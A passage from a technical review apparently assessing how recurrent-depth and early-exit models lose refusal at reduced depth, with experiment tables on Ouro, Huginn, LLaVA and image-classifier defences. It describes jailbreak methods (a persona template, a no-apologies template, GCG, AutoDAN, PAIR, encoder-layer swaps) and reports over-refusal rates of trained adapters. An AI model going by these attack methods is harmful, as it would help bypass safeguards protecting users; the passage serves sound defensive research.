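| 1 | 6.6 (2.4 to 11.8) | 43.0 (37.1 to 52.0) |
| 2 | 61.4 (53.9 to 66.9) | 69.3 (64.4 to 73.3) |
| 3 | 74.8 (71.3 to 76.8) | 77.4 (73.2 to 81.7) |
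| 4 | 76.5 (74.1 to 80.0) | 79.6 (76.0 to 83.1) |

At one loop, random-depth training has a large and consistent advantage over last-loop training, but few operators would want a model that solves 30% of school maths problems and refuses more than half of harmless requests. Two loops is more realistic, and there the advantage averages 8 points, with overlapping ranges. The main comparison made the advantage at two loops look about twice as large because it used the run in which last-loop training did worst at that setting.

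At full depth the advantage is 3 points, only about one standard error. Harmful compliance averaged 1.4% with the random-loop loss and 0.9% with the last-loop loss. The full-depth comparison is the most relevant one for models that always run all their layers, and it shows no clear benefit from training the earlier readouts.

### The same comparison on Huginn

The released version of Huginn gives harmful help on 45.5% of harmful prompts at 32 loops. Azizi and colleagues trained it with the last-loop and random-loop losses.

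| Loops | Harmful compliance: last loop | Harmful compliance: random loop | Refusal gap: last loop | Refusal gap: random loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.4% | 0.8% | −19.4 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 43.2% | 2.7% | −5.0 | 11.9 |
| 4 | 19.4% | 4.0% | 45.3 | 37.9 |
| 8 | 4.0% | 2.7% | 52.3 | 45.8 |
| 16 | 3.1% | 2.3% | 56.8 | 53.1 |
| 32 | 3.1% | 1.9% | 57.0 | 53.2 |

In Huginn, the random-loop loss again produced a safe model at every depth. It also made the text much more fluent at one loop, where 96% of answers to harmful prompts passed the check for broken text, up from 12% with the last-loop loss. Random-loop training reduced harmful help in the shallow settings, but from four loops upwards it gave a smaller refusal gap than last-loop training. The random-loop loss therefore helped both models at very low depth, but at greater depth it made only Ouro better at telling harmful prompts from harmless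 ones.

With eight or more loops, last-loop training already reduced harmful compliance to 4% or less. The problem that random-loop training solves in Huginn therefore appears only when an operator cuts the computation by far more than half. Azizi and colleagues report no maths scores for the Huginn adapters.

### Attacks that were absent from training

Combining a jailbreak with a low loop count can produce more harmful help than either does alone. Before any extra training, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking gave harmful help on 8% of plain harmful prompts at full depth. A persona template, which asks for dialogue from a morally unconstrained character in a novel, raised this to 72%. When the model ran only one loop, the rate was 45% without the template and 83% with it.

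Azizi and colleagues then tested the Ouro-1.4B adapters on the persona template and on one that forbids the model to open with an apology or words such as "cannot". The adapters had been trained only on plain harmful prompts. The table gives the results at full depth and the highest harmful compliance at any of the four loop counts.

| Template | Training | Harmful compliance | Highest at any depth | Refusal gap |
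|---|---|---|---|---|
| No apologies | None | 14.6% | 35.4% | 62.0 |
| No apologies | Last loop | 6.4% | 6.4% | 71.9 |
| No apologies | Random loop | 8.2% | 8.2% | 66.2 |
| Persona | None | 70.1% | 72.1% | 13.4 |
| Persona | Last loop | 11.3% | 15.5% | 32.8 |
| Persona | Random loop | 23.3% | 23.3% | 36.8 |

Both kinds of training helped a lot, but output-only training protected at least as well as the random-loop loss, even at the worst depth. Under the persona template, the random-loop adapter gave about twice as many harmful answers as the output-only adapter. That difference is about two standard errors, with at most 100 harmful prompts per test and one training run of each kind. Still, if training refusals at several depths made them harder to bypass, one would expect the opposite result.

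Some of the protection came from refusing more prompts overall, including harmless ones. With the persona template, the untrained model refused 13.4% of harmless prompts, the last-loop adapter 53.8% and the random-loop adapter 37.6%. The random-loop adapter refused fewer harmful and harmless prompts than the last-loop adapter, and its refusal gap was slightly better. Both templates are fixed text, so neither tests what an adaptive attacker could do.

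### A second test, with stronger attacks

In *Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) attacked the same Ouro models with GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR, which search for prompts that work on a particular model. They built attacks against each of the four loops and tried every attack at every depth.

They trained the models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to the same prompt. Let $r_d(y)$ be the change since the start of training in the log-probability of answer $y$, read out after loop $d$. For a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$, the loss at that loop is

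$$p_d = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[r_d(y^+) - r_d(y^-)]\big)$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly the difference counts. Ordinary DPO uses only $p_4$. Their LoopDPO averages $p_1$ to $p_4$, so it has the same equal weighting as Azizi and colleagues' random-loop loss. Both versions started from a model that they had already fine-tuned on safe answers with a last-loop loss.

| Training | 1.4B: attack success, all depths | 1.4B: four loops | 2.6B: attack success, all depths | 2.6B: four loops |
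|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.4% | 61.1% | 65.7% | 71.5% |
| Fine-tuning only | 23.8% | 42.5% | 45.9% | 43.7% |
| DPO | 21.1% | 35.4% | 44.9% | 37.6% |
| LoopDPO | 21.9% | 38.6% | 45.2% | 42.6% |
| SafeBridge | 4.6% | 4.2% | 9.9% | 8.3% |

Spreading the loss over all four loops gave no extra protection on average and slightly less at full depth, probably in part because the last loop's loss counted for only a quarter of the total. This is a weak test of the idea, because DPO itself added little to the first round of fine-tuning. In 44% of the training pairs both answers were unsafe, so the model was often learning to prefer one harmful answer to another. Wang and colleagues give no over-refusal rates for LoopDPO, so we can't tell whether it had the main benefit that Azizi and colleagues found.

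Their over-refusal results for last-loop training do support Azizi and colleagues. After fine-tuning, Ouro-1.4B refused 1.2% of XSTest's safe prompts at four loops, 62.8% at two and 1.2% at one, so over-refusal does not rise steadily as the number of loops falls.

Wang and colleagues' own method, SafeBridge, did far better than the rest. It computes losses at loops 2, 3 and 4, but it also gives each of those loops its own small set of adjustable weights, passes the second loop's hidden state directly to later loops, and uses labels that mark each answer as safe or unsafe. Average attack success on one benchmark rose from 4.4% to 20.8% without the part of the loss that uses these labels, and to 15.4% without the separate weights. Wang and colleagues did not test a version that computed the loss only at the last loop and kept everything else, so their results do not show that the earlier losses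 were necessary. They also built each set of attacks once and reused it on every version of the model, so no attack was designed to defeat SafeBridge.

More loops did not always make the untrained models safer. The average success rate of the three attacks on Ouro-1.4B rose from 29.9% at one loop to 61.1% at four. With fewer loops, the model may be too weak to follow an elaborate prompt or write a usable answer. For plain harmful requests, however, the success rate fell from 39.3% at two loops to 24.4% at four, which agrees with Azizi and colleagues that halving the loops makes this model less safe.

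### Does random-loop training cost accuracy?

Azizi and colleagues say that random-loop training does not reduce accuracy at full depth, because Ouro-1.4B solved 94 of 120 GSM8K problems (78.3%) both before and after it. On the same problems, the last-loop adapter solved 96 (80.0%) and the exit-gate adapter solved 101 (84.2%).

The standard error of a score $p$ on $n$ problems is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.783 \times 0.217}{120}} \approx 0.038$$

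or 3.8 percentage points. If the two models' errors were independent, the difference between two such scores would have a standard error of 5.3 points, and a 95% confidence interval would extend about 10 points either way. Two equal scores are therefore compatible with a substantial loss of accuracy. By the same calculation, the exit-gate adapter's lead of 5.8 points is only 1.2 standard errors.

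This overstates the uncertainty somewhat, because models tend to fail on the same problems. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing models question by question for this reason. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) notes that the variance of the difference shrinks as the two models' results become more correlated. Azizi and colleagues publish only the totals, not the results for each problem. If the trained and untrained models disagreed on 20 problems, with each right on 10 of them, the 95% interval would still extend about 7 points either way.

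The repeated runs suggest that the random-loop loss may slightly reduce accuracy. The run in the main comparison was the best of the three with that loss, and the other two solved 88 problems each. The average was 75.0%, compared with 78.9% for the last-loop loss. Repeating the training does not remove the error from testing on only 120 problems, so the drop of about 4 points is a rough estimate at best. The last-loop adapter is a fairer baseline than the untrained model, because both adapters were trained on 600 GSM8K training problems, which could hide a drop in accuracy when the random-loop adapter is compared with the untrained model.

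The drop in accuracy is easier to see at one loop, from 43.3% (52 problems) to 30.0% (36 problems). Most of this drop has little to do with the choice of loop, since the other two adapters fell to 31.7%. Oddly, random-loop training did not do better here, even though it trained the first loop's readout directly on worked maths solutions.

Wang and colleagues used all 1,319 GSM8K test problems, which reduces the standard error of each score to about 1.1 points. At full depth, Ouro-1.4B scored 78.2% before training, 80.5% after DPO and 80.8% after SafeBridge. This suggests that training with a loss at several depths need not reduce accuracy, at least when the model has separate weights for each depth. They did not report a score for LoopDPO.

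### Removing layers from an ordinary model

Any model gets worse with less computation, so Azizi and colleagues checked whether ordinary transformers lose refusal in the same way. They shortened Qwen3-1.7B, which has 28 layers, apparently by removing layers from the end. With seven layers left, it produced strings of word fragments, which the judge labelled as refusals for both harmful and harmless prompts.

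Milder cuts make a better comparison:

| Model | Layers removed | Answers that were not broken | GSM8K | Refusal gap | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 99.6% | 73.3% | 75.0 | 8.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1 | 98.1% | 63.3% | 73.1 | 9.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2 | 35.0% | 45.8% | 67.0 | 14.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 0 | 100% | 66.7% | 54.0 | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 1 | 72.3% | 34.2% | 43.7 | 0.5% |
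| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 2 | 44.2% | 14.2% | 39.4 | 0.9% |

With two layers removed, Qwen3-1.7B kept 89% of its refusal gap but only 62% of its accuracy. These ordinary models lost the ability to do school maths before they lost the ability to refuse, whereas Ouro-1.4B-Thinking lost the ability to refuse first. Azizi and colleagues take this as evidence that the safety problem is specific to recurrent depth.

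A simpler explanation is that Ouro learned to work at reduced depth and the Qwen models did not. Zhu and colleagues trained each of Ouro's loops to predict text. The 26th layer of Qwen3-1.7B had no such training, and removing the layers after it damages the model's language before it causes many refusals to fail. The layer-skipping results described earlier fit this explanation, because FlexiDepth seldom got stuck repeating itself but gave harmful answers to far more jailbreak prompts than the full Llama model did.

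Ordinary transformers that always run in full therefore don't have the problem that random-loop training was designed to solve. Ordinary models trained to exit early might well have it, and a refusal loss at random depths would be natural to try on them. It might work less well than in Ouro, because their layers don't share weights, so refusals learned at the last layer would spread less easily to earlier ones.

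## Reinforcement learning at early exits of an image encoder

A model that accepts images has an image encoder, a separate stack of layers that processes the picture before passing it to the language model. In work presented at a 2025 machine-learning conference, Bachu and colleagues found that using the output of an earlier encoder layer can make such a model answer harmful requests it normally refuses. They then used reinforcement learning to restore refusal. They varied only the encoder's depth, so the language model always ran all its layers and produced its text from the last one.

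### Swapping the encoder layer

They first described the weakness in *Unfair Alignment* (2024), an early version of the paper. Their main test model, LLaVA-1.5, has an encoder with 24 layers, a small projection network and a language model, Vicuna-7B, with 32 layers. The encoder turns the image into vectors, the projection network converts these to the format of word vectors, and Vicuna reads them together with the user's text. If $e_\ell(v)$ is the encoder's output for image $v$ after layer $\ell$, $g$ is the projection network and $x$ is the text, the model samples its answer $y$ from

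$$\pi_\phi\big(y \mid g(e_\ell(v)),\, x\big)$$

where $\pi_\phi$ is the language model with weights $\phi$. By default, $\ell$ is the last layer. All encoder layers produce vectors of the same size, so any of them can take its place without other changes.

Given a photo of a city skyline and a request for bomb-making instructions, LLaVA-1.5 refused when it used image features from layer 24 of the encoder but listed materials when it used features from layer 9 or 15. LLaVA-NeXT, a later version, refused to explain how to make a drug pipe but gave instructions with features from layers 10 and 12. The evidence for Llama 3.2 Vision is less clear. Bachu and colleagues present two of its answers as harmful, but one only misdescribes a picture of a television as a person holding a crack pipe.

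### How unsafe each exit is

The main test set had 100 prompts but only ten different harmful requests, each paired with the same ten harmless images. Llama Guard, a text classifier, labeled the answers safe or unsafe, and three volunteers rated a sample without knowing which exit had produced them. The table gives the attack success rate for LLaVA-1.5 before any extra training.

| Encoder layers | Llama Guard, 2024 version | Llama Guard, 2025 version | Human raters |
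|---|---|---|---|
| Early (1–8) | 50.0% | 75.4% | 29.5% |
| Middle (9–16) | 46.6% | 70.0% | 55.1% |
| Late (17–24) | 21.4% | 48.5% | 66.0% |

The toxicity scores in the two versions of the paper match, so the two Llama Guard columns are probably for the same answers. Yet the rates in those columns differ by 23 to 27 points, about as much as the later safety training changed the rates.

The human raters also reversed the order, rating the late exits the most harmful and the early ones the least. This may be because early exits occasionally produce incomplete or incoherent text. At layer 7, for example, LLaVA-1.5 answered the bomb request with "Yes, I can make a bomb using common household items." Llama Guard classified this as unsafe, although it would not help anyone make a bomb. The volunteers agreed closely with one another (Fleiss' kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement), but each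 rated only 200 answers across all the settings, so each of their percentages may be based on fewer than 20 answers.

The claim that safety declines steadily towards the early layers therefore depends on the judge. The tables also include the default layer in the late group without giving its rate separately, so they do not show how much less safe the other exits are than the normal model.

In Llama 3.2 Vision, the 2024 version found an average attack success rate of 13.7% over the first ten layers, 0.4% over the next ten and 1.3% over the last twelve. One of the first ten layers reached 58%, which is over 40% of the sum of their rates.

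### Why a harmless picture could weaken refusal

Bachu and colleagues explain the weakness as a failure to generalise. The language model learned to behave safely with features from one encoder layer. Its training did not cover harmful requests combined with features from another layer, so it may fail to refuse them.

Their abstract also says that harmful information is distributed unevenly across the encoder's layers, which is harder to defend. The encoder processes only a harmless picture and never receives the request, so none of its layers can contain information about how dangerous the request is. In a summary for general readers, Bachu and colleagues liken the early exit to stopping the model before it applies its safety mechanisms. That comparison is misleading because the language model, which does receive the request, still runs in full.

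Unfamiliar inputs are the more plausible explanation, but it does not fit the two main models equally well. Llama 3.2 had safety training with images, while LLaVA-1.5 had it only in its language model. LLaVA's safety training therefore did not include even the default image features, though its ordinary training did. Llama 3.2 kept refusing at most exits, including many presumably not used in its safety training. Safety training with images may therefore carry over fairly well to other encoder layers, and refusal may fail only when features are very unfamiliar.

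### Training with L-PPO

The remedy, L-PPO, adapts proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that developers often use to train chat models on human preferences. The training prompts pair harmful questions from the RedTeam-2K collection with harmless images. Training updates only LoRA adapters in the language model and leaves the encoder frozen.

For a chosen exit $\ell$, the system passes the features from that layer to the language model, which samples an answer. A reward model based on GPT-2 then scores the answer. It learned to do so from a dataset of 160,000 prompts with responses and human preferences between them. To stop the language model from drifting too far from its original behaviour, training subtracts a penalty from the score:

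$$R(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

Here $R$ is the reward model's score, $\pi_0$ is the model before training, and both probabilities depend on the picture and the request. The weight $\beta$ starts at 0.2 and adjusts during training to keep the drift near a target.

PPO next estimates an advantage $A_t$ for each token, which measures how much better the answer turned out than expected at that point. A second learned predictor, $V$, supplies the expectation:

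$$A_t = \sum_{k \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^k \delta_{t+k}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the input and the answer so far, $r_t$ is the reward at that step and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. With $\lambda = 0$ the estimate relies on the predictor's view of the next step, and with $\lambda = 1$ it relies on the rewards that actually followed, which are less biased but noisier.

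Finally, the algorithm updates the adapters to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\big(q_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(q_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)\right]$$

where $q_t$ is the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the model sampled it. A positive advantage makes a token more likely, but the objective gives no further credit once $q_t$ exceeds $1+\epsilon$. This keeps a few lucky answers from changing the model abruptly.

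L-PPO scores whole answers written by the full language model and gives it no refusal to copy. A cross-entropy loss on a middle-layer readout instead trains the model to reproduce a written refusal, and it scores a prediction taken from partway through the language model. Changing the encoder's exit layer $\ell$ changes the language model's input but not the layer that produces its output, so in that respect L-PPO is more like ordinary safety training on a new kind of input than like intermediate-layer refusal training.

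Bachu and colleagues argue that L-PPO ensures a reduction in the weakness at the chosen exit. They rely on an existing theorem for reinforcement learning, which gives a lower limit on the new model's expected reward $J(\pi')$:

$$J(\pi') \ge L_\pi(\pi') - \frac{4m\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\rho^2$$

Here $L_\pi(\pi')$ estimates the new reward from the old model's answers, $m$ is the largest possible advantage in absolute value, and $\rho$ is the largest change in the model's output probabilities in any situation. The guarantee is weak in practice. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor in front of $m\rho^2$ is 39,600, so an improvement is guaranteed only for tiny updates. The guarantee also applies only to the reward model's score, which can rise without the answers becoming safer.

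### Harmful answers before and after

The table shows the results for LLaVA-1.5. Llama Guard classifies each attack as successful or not, and Perspective API scores toxicity from 0 to 100. Reward is the average score from a reward model of the kind used in training.

| Test set | Encoder layers | Attack success: before | After | Toxicity: before | After | Reward: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
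| Ten requests, ten images | Early | 75.4% | 45.2% | 8.2 | 4.9 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| | Middle | 70.0% | 47.5% | 12.9 | 6.6 | −0.34 | 0.46 |
| | Late | 48.5% | 21.3% | 11.0 | 7.2 | −0.52 | 0.90 |
| RedTeam-2K questions kept out of training | Early | 53.8% | 18.4% | 9.0 | 5.5 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| | Middle | 49.3% | 9.6% | 8.4 | 5.4 | −0.54 | 0.27 |
| | Late | 48.6% | 3.5% | 6.3 | 4.7 | −0.72 | 0.20 |
| AdvBench with everyday photos | Early | 83.3% | 67.9% | 7.0 | 5.2 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
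| | Middle | 53.5% | 37.8% | 5.6 | 4.4 | −0.28 | 0.45 |
| | Late | 51.2% | 21.6% | 6.0 | 5.1 | −0.83 | 0.47 |

The main result is a reduction of up to 48% in attack success and 33.64% in toxicity. These must be relative reductions, not percentage points, because average toxicity never exceeded 12.9. Averaged over all three test sets, attack success fell by 49% (from 59.3% to 30.3%) and toxicity by 34% (from 8.3 to 5.5), which is close to the reported figures. Attack success on the RedTeam-2K questions fell by 79%, so "up to 48%" understates the best case.

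That test set came from the same source as the training questions. On the other two test sets, attack success fell by 41% and 32%. Even these may not be fully independent of the training data, because RedTeam-2K includes some AdvBench prompts.

The retrained model still gave many harmful answers, with an attack success rate between 4% and 68%, depending on the exit and test set. Its language model, by far the largest part, was also intact. Bernstein (2025) therefore overstates the result in *UCR researchers fortify AI against rogue rewiring*, a university press release, by writing that the model "reliably refused to answer dangerous queries" with only a fraction of its original architecture.

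The measures have different weaknesses. A rise in reward mostly confirms that the training achieved its objective. Perspective API gives higher toxicity scores to text containing harmful words, even in a refusal, so "I'm sorry" scored 1.7 while a polite refusal to write a manual on sexual harassment scored 42. A model can therefore lower its toxicity score by refusing more vaguely. Some of LLaVA's answers after L-PPO were vague in this way, such as "I'm sorry, I'm not sure what you're asking."

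The human ratings are the best evidence that the training worked. The average share of answers that volunteers rated harmful fell from 50.2% to 16.7% on the set with ten requests, and from 62.5% to 17.8% on AdvBench with photos. These reductions are larger than those measured with Llama Guard, perhaps because the volunteers were less likely to count harmless or garbled text as harmful.

Bachu and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning, which trains on written answers with a token-level loss. On the ten-request set, fine-tuning cut average attack success only from 64.6% to 55.1%, while L-PPO cut it to 38.0%. Fine-tuning made almost no difference at the middle exits. The researchers suspect that the token-level loss overfits, but they do not describe the training answers or say which encoder layer the image representations came from. The baseline looks weak next to the output-only training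 in Xue and colleagues' text-only experiments. The comparison is too poorly specified to show that reinforcement learning suits early exits better than a cross-entropy loss.

### Other exits and other attacks

L-PPO trains for one exit at a time, so the before-and-after figures for each layer seem to come from models trained for that layer. Bachu and colleagues do not report testing whether training at layer 9, for example, protects layer 15 or the default layer. They leave training for all exits at once to future work, because each layer represents the image differently and a joint objective might weaken the protection or make the model less useful. Their summary for general readers, however, describes a model that learns to refuse across several stages of processing.

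An operator who changes exits from one image to the next might therefore need a separate adapter for each exit. Random-depth training avoids this in models that reuse their layers by varying the depth within a single run. Varying the encoder's exit layer in the same way would be a simple extension of L-PPO, and testing every trained model at every exit would show whether it was necessary.

The researchers also did not test L-PPO against adversarial attacks, such as by searching for prompts or altered images that get past the retrained model's refusals. Their test requests are plainly worded and their images harmless, so only the change of encoder layer might defeat refusal. An attacker who can choose the exit would presumably also have the weights, and could simply remove the adapter.

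Bachu and colleagues present the early exit as a sign that safety training depends on which encoder layer the image features come from, not as a new jailbreak. This dependence may matter more for new designs than for attacks, since some recent models combine features from several encoder layers to improve their reasoning.

### Effects on harmless questions

L-PPO changed average accuracy by less than one point on VQA-v2, a set of questions about images used to measure ordinary ability. Accuracy rose from 24.8% to 24.9% at the early exits, and fell from 47.3% to 46.5% at the middle ones and from 74.1% to 73.3% at the late ones.

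It also seems unlikely that many people would use the early exits. Before training, the model answered only about a quarter of the questions correctly with them, and stopping early saves little computation because the encoder is much smaller than the language model. The late exits are more realistic, and L-PPO more than halved attack success there on all three test sets.

To measure over-refusal, Bachu and colleagues paired 150 safe prompts from XSTest with everyday photos and counted replies containing stock refusal phrases. The refusal rate fell from 8.4% to 6.5% at early exits and from 2.7% to 2.3% at middle exits, but rose from 2.9% to 3.2% at late exits. By this measure, the model did not become safer by refusing indiscriminately, unlike the Ouro adapters that refused most harmless prompts at one loop. However, phrase matching can miss evasive replies, and a model that has learned to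 respond to harmful requests with confusion might respond to harmless ones the same way.

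## Classifiers at many depths in image recognition, and the attacks that tested them

Deciding at several depths could help because an input that fools the last layer may not fool the middle ones. Zhao and colleagues used a version of this argument when they suggested that jailbreaks leave some layers favouring refusal, but their method discards the extra readouts after training. Researchers in image recognition have kept such readouts, combined them to classify images, and attacked the resulting classifiers. The best-known defence of this kind did very well in standard tests but much worse against attacks designed for it.

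### Why an attacker might have to fool every layer

The counterpart of a jailbreak in image recognition is an adversarial example, a picture that an attacker has altered so slightly that people barely notice, but enough that a classifier mislabels it. In the usual test, the attacker may change each colour value, on a scale of 0 to 255, by at most 8. Robust accuracy is the share of pictures that the classifier still labels correctly after the attack, and it is about zero for an ordinary classifier.

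Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, fitted a linear classifier to every layer of ResNet152, a deep image recogniser, on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. They altered pictures to fool the network's final classifier. The classifiers on most earlier layers kept nearly all their accuracy, and the attacker's chosen class became likely only in the very last layers. For example, if the attack made the network label a dog as a car, most of its layers still contained the features of a dog.

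They also attacked other layers one at a time. Fooling an early, middle or late layer had little effect on layers at the other two depths.

A majority vote among readouts helps only when they fail on different inputs. Suppose each of three readouts fails on 10% of attacked inputs. The vote fails when at least two of them fail together, which happens on only 2.8% of those inputs if their failures are independent. If they always fail on the same inputs, the vote fails on 10%, the same as a single readout.

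But each of these attacks targeted a single layer and wasn't designed to affect the others. The experiment shows that fooling one layer doesn't automatically fool the rest, but not that fooling them all at once is hard. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan averaged the layers' scores, robust accuracy fell to zero at an attack limit of about 3 colour steps, the same as for the last layer alone, which already suggested that combining layers might not add much protection.

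### How CrossMax combines the layers

They blamed the averaging, because an attacker can push one layer to an extreme score that then dominates the average. Their alternative, CrossMax, borrows from Vickrey auctions, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, which limits the effect of one extreme bid.

Let $z_{ic}$ be the score that layer $i$ gives to class $c$. CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest score, and then subtracts each class's highest remaining score:

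$$a_{ic} = z_{ic} - \max_{c'} z_{ic'}, \qquad b_{ic} = a_{ic} - \max_{i'} a_{i'c}$$

The final score of class $c$ is the median of $b_{ic}$ over the layers, and the class with the highest final score wins.

Here is a made-up example with three layers and three classes. The picture shows a dog, but the attacker has made the last layer classify it as a car. Each cell gives the scores for dog, car and ship, in that order.

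| Layer | Raw scores | After the first subtraction | After the second subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 3, 1, 2 | 0, −2, −1 | 0, −2, 0 |
| Middle | 5, 2, 1 | 0, −3, −4 | 0, −3, −3 |
| Last | 4, 14, 0 | −10, 0, −14 | −10, 0, −13 |

The averages of the raw scores are 4, 5.7 and 1, so plain averaging picks the car. The medians in the last column are 0, −2 and −3, so CrossMax picks the dog. Averaging the last column instead of taking the median would still pick the car.

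Fort and Lakshminarayanan say the second subtraction stops any one class from dominating. In their tests with ten separate networks and a limit of 4 colour steps, robust accuracy was 22% with both subtractions, 4% with only the first, and zero with only the second or with both in reverse order.

For the layers of a single network, they replaced the median with each class's third-highest score across layers. This comes close to requiring an attacker to fool every layer. Each layer's top class gets a score of 0, which is the maximum, so the right class keeps the top score as long as at least three layers rank it first. The attacker can then at best force a tie, which takes only three layers that agree on a wrong class.

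### The robust accuracy they claimed

The complete defence also includes a component unrelated to depth. The network receives four copies of each picture at once, at resolutions from 32 × 32 down to 4 × 4 pixels, with random noise and small random shifts in position, contrast and colour. The table shows how Fort and Lakshminarayanan's ResNet152 models did against the standard set of attacks called AutoAttack, in the version for models that use randomness. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

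| Model | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, no attack | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several resolutions only | 89.2% | 41.4% | 65.7% | 25.0% |
| With CrossMax over layers | 87.1% | 53.1% | 65.7% | 46.3% |
| Three such models combined | 90.2% | 71.9% | 67.7% | 48.2% |
| Best earlier model | – | 73.7% | – | 42.7% |

The earlier models had used adversarial training, which adds attacked pictures with their correct labels to the training set. This takes a lot of computation, so matching those models without it would have been remarkable. With a little adversarial training added, the new defence reached 78.1% and 51.3%.

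The paper's results called for caution even before anyone else tested the model. The CIFAR-10 figures come from 128 pictures, so a score of 72% has a standard error of 4 points. The paper also lists separate figures for the two attacks in the set, and these are lower than the headline figure. For the best CIFAR-100 model they are 40.6% and 37.3%, both below the earlier record. The headline figure may be higher because the model draws new random noise on every run, so a picture can fool it on one run and not on the next.

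On CIFAR-10, deciding at many depths contributed less than the other parts. Using several resolutions gave 41%, deciding at many depths added about 12 points, and combining three models added another 19. On CIFAR-100, deciding at many depths added 21 points, nearly half of the total.

### An attack designed for the defence

A few months later, Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024) reported in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* that the defence was not robust. They adapted standard attacks to the complete defence, including its randomness and the way it combines layers. In their corrected evaluation, robust accuracy fell from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100.

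They attribute the earlier results to gradient masking. Most attack algorithms follow the gradient, which measures how a small change to each pixel would alter the classifier's scores. A defence masks its gradients if they no longer guide the attack to a picture that fools the classifier, even though a small change to the original picture would produce one. The attack then fails, and the defence appears more robust than it is.

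Both the randomness and CrossMax could plausibly have this effect. Noise changes the gradient from one run to the next. Apart from the subtractions, a median or third-highest score depends directly on only one layer's score, so the gradient gives little information about how to change the other layers' scores.

A small experiment on CrossMax alone supports this. In the public code project *Evaluate-CrossMax-Ensemble*, KellerJordan combined ten separately trained networks, once with CrossMax and once by plain averaging. Pictures made to attack the CrossMax version left both versions with 78% accuracy. Plain averaging is known to be fragile, so the attack had failed to find good adversarial examples. Pictures made to attack the plain average cut both versions to about 2%. The experiment combined whole networks rather than layers, and its attack on CrossMax was weaker than the one Fort and Lakshminarayanan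 used, but it is hard to see what protection CrossMax added.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan had checked for gradient masking and thought it very unlikely. In one of their models, replacing the second-highest score with an average lowered robust accuracy from 58% to 39%, not to zero. That check kept the random noise and both subtractions, so it could not rule out masking from them.

They had also hypothesised that a model is robust if attacks on it usually look meaningful to people. Attacks on their model did look meaningful, such as one that turned a pear into two apples by drawing an edge down the middle. But the model was much less accurate under the later attack, which counts against the hypothesis, or at least against relying on it instead of testing with a strong attack.

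### Fort's reply, and what remains of each claim

The first version of the evaluation reported robust accuracy near zero. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, showed that this was partly due to a bug. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds, and each round limited the change relative to the previous round's picture instead of the original. The changes therefore added up to about 16 colour steps after two rounds and 31 after four, and could reach 160, at which point the picture is visibly damaged. Zhang and the senior researcher on the evaluation, Florian Tramèr, acknowledged the mistake.

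With the limit enforced, Fort measured robust accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 for a model that used all 54 layers of ResNet152. It was stronger than the model in the evaluation, which came from a quick public demonstration.

The two sides now disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Fort is right that the defence retains some robustness, since an ordinary network has almost none. Zhang and colleagues are right that the original figures were far too high, which matters more. Even Fort's figure is less than half the 48% first claimed and well below the 42.7% of the best adversarially trained model. It is also preliminary and comes from an inventor of the defence. Any such figure is only an upper limit on robustness, because a better attack may exist.

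Fort adds that some successful attacks may not be real failures. A lecture audience saw two attacked pictures and a short list of classes. Most people agreed with the model's labels, which were "road" for a house and "mountain" for a sea. If this were common, robust accuracy would understate the model's performance. But two pictures can't show how common it is, and the adversarially trained models in the comparison faced the same limit of 8 steps.

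Neither paper shows how much the layers contribute to robustness. In the original tests, using several resolutions alone gave 25% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-100, more than the whole defence achieved in the corrected evaluation. The remaining robustness could therefore come entirely from the resolutions and the noise.

### Why exits that share layers fail together

*NEO-KD* (2023) studies networks with several early exits, each of which can supply the output. It starts from the more pessimistic view that an attack on one exit can also defeat later ones. Exit 5, for example, uses all the layers that exit 4 uses, plus one more block. An attack that corrupts the features at exit 4 therefore also corrupts the input to that block, so exit 5 may fail too.

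The researchers measured this on a seven-exit network that they had adversarially trained on CIFAR-100. They attacked one exit at a time, using images that every exit classified correctly. The attacks fooled the targeted exit 77% of the time and the other exits 24% of the time on average. They were more likely to fool exits near the target than distant ones. For example, attacks on exit 6 fooled exit 7 42% of the time, but attacks on exit 1 fooled it only 13% of the time. This agrees fairly well with Fort and Lakshminarayanan's finding that an attack mainly affects nearby layers.

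When the researchers trained all the exits to imitate the last one, a common way to improve early exits, the average success rate of attacks at exits they did not target rose from 24% to 33%. Refusal training at several depths might have a similar effect, because it trains every readout to produce the same refusal.

The NEO-KD method tries to make the exits differ. Let $f_i(x)$ be exit $i$'s predicted probabilities for the original picture $x$, let $x'$ be the attacked picture and $y$ the right label, and let $\ell$ be the cross-entropy loss. For each exit, training minimises

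$$\ell(f_i(x), y) + \ell(f_i(x'), y) + \gamma_i\,(\alpha N_i + \beta O_i)$$

The first two terms are ordinary adversarial training, and $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma_i$ are weights. $N_i$ pulls exit $i$'s prediction on the attacked picture towards the average prediction that it and its immediate neighbours make on the original, so each exit has a slightly different target.

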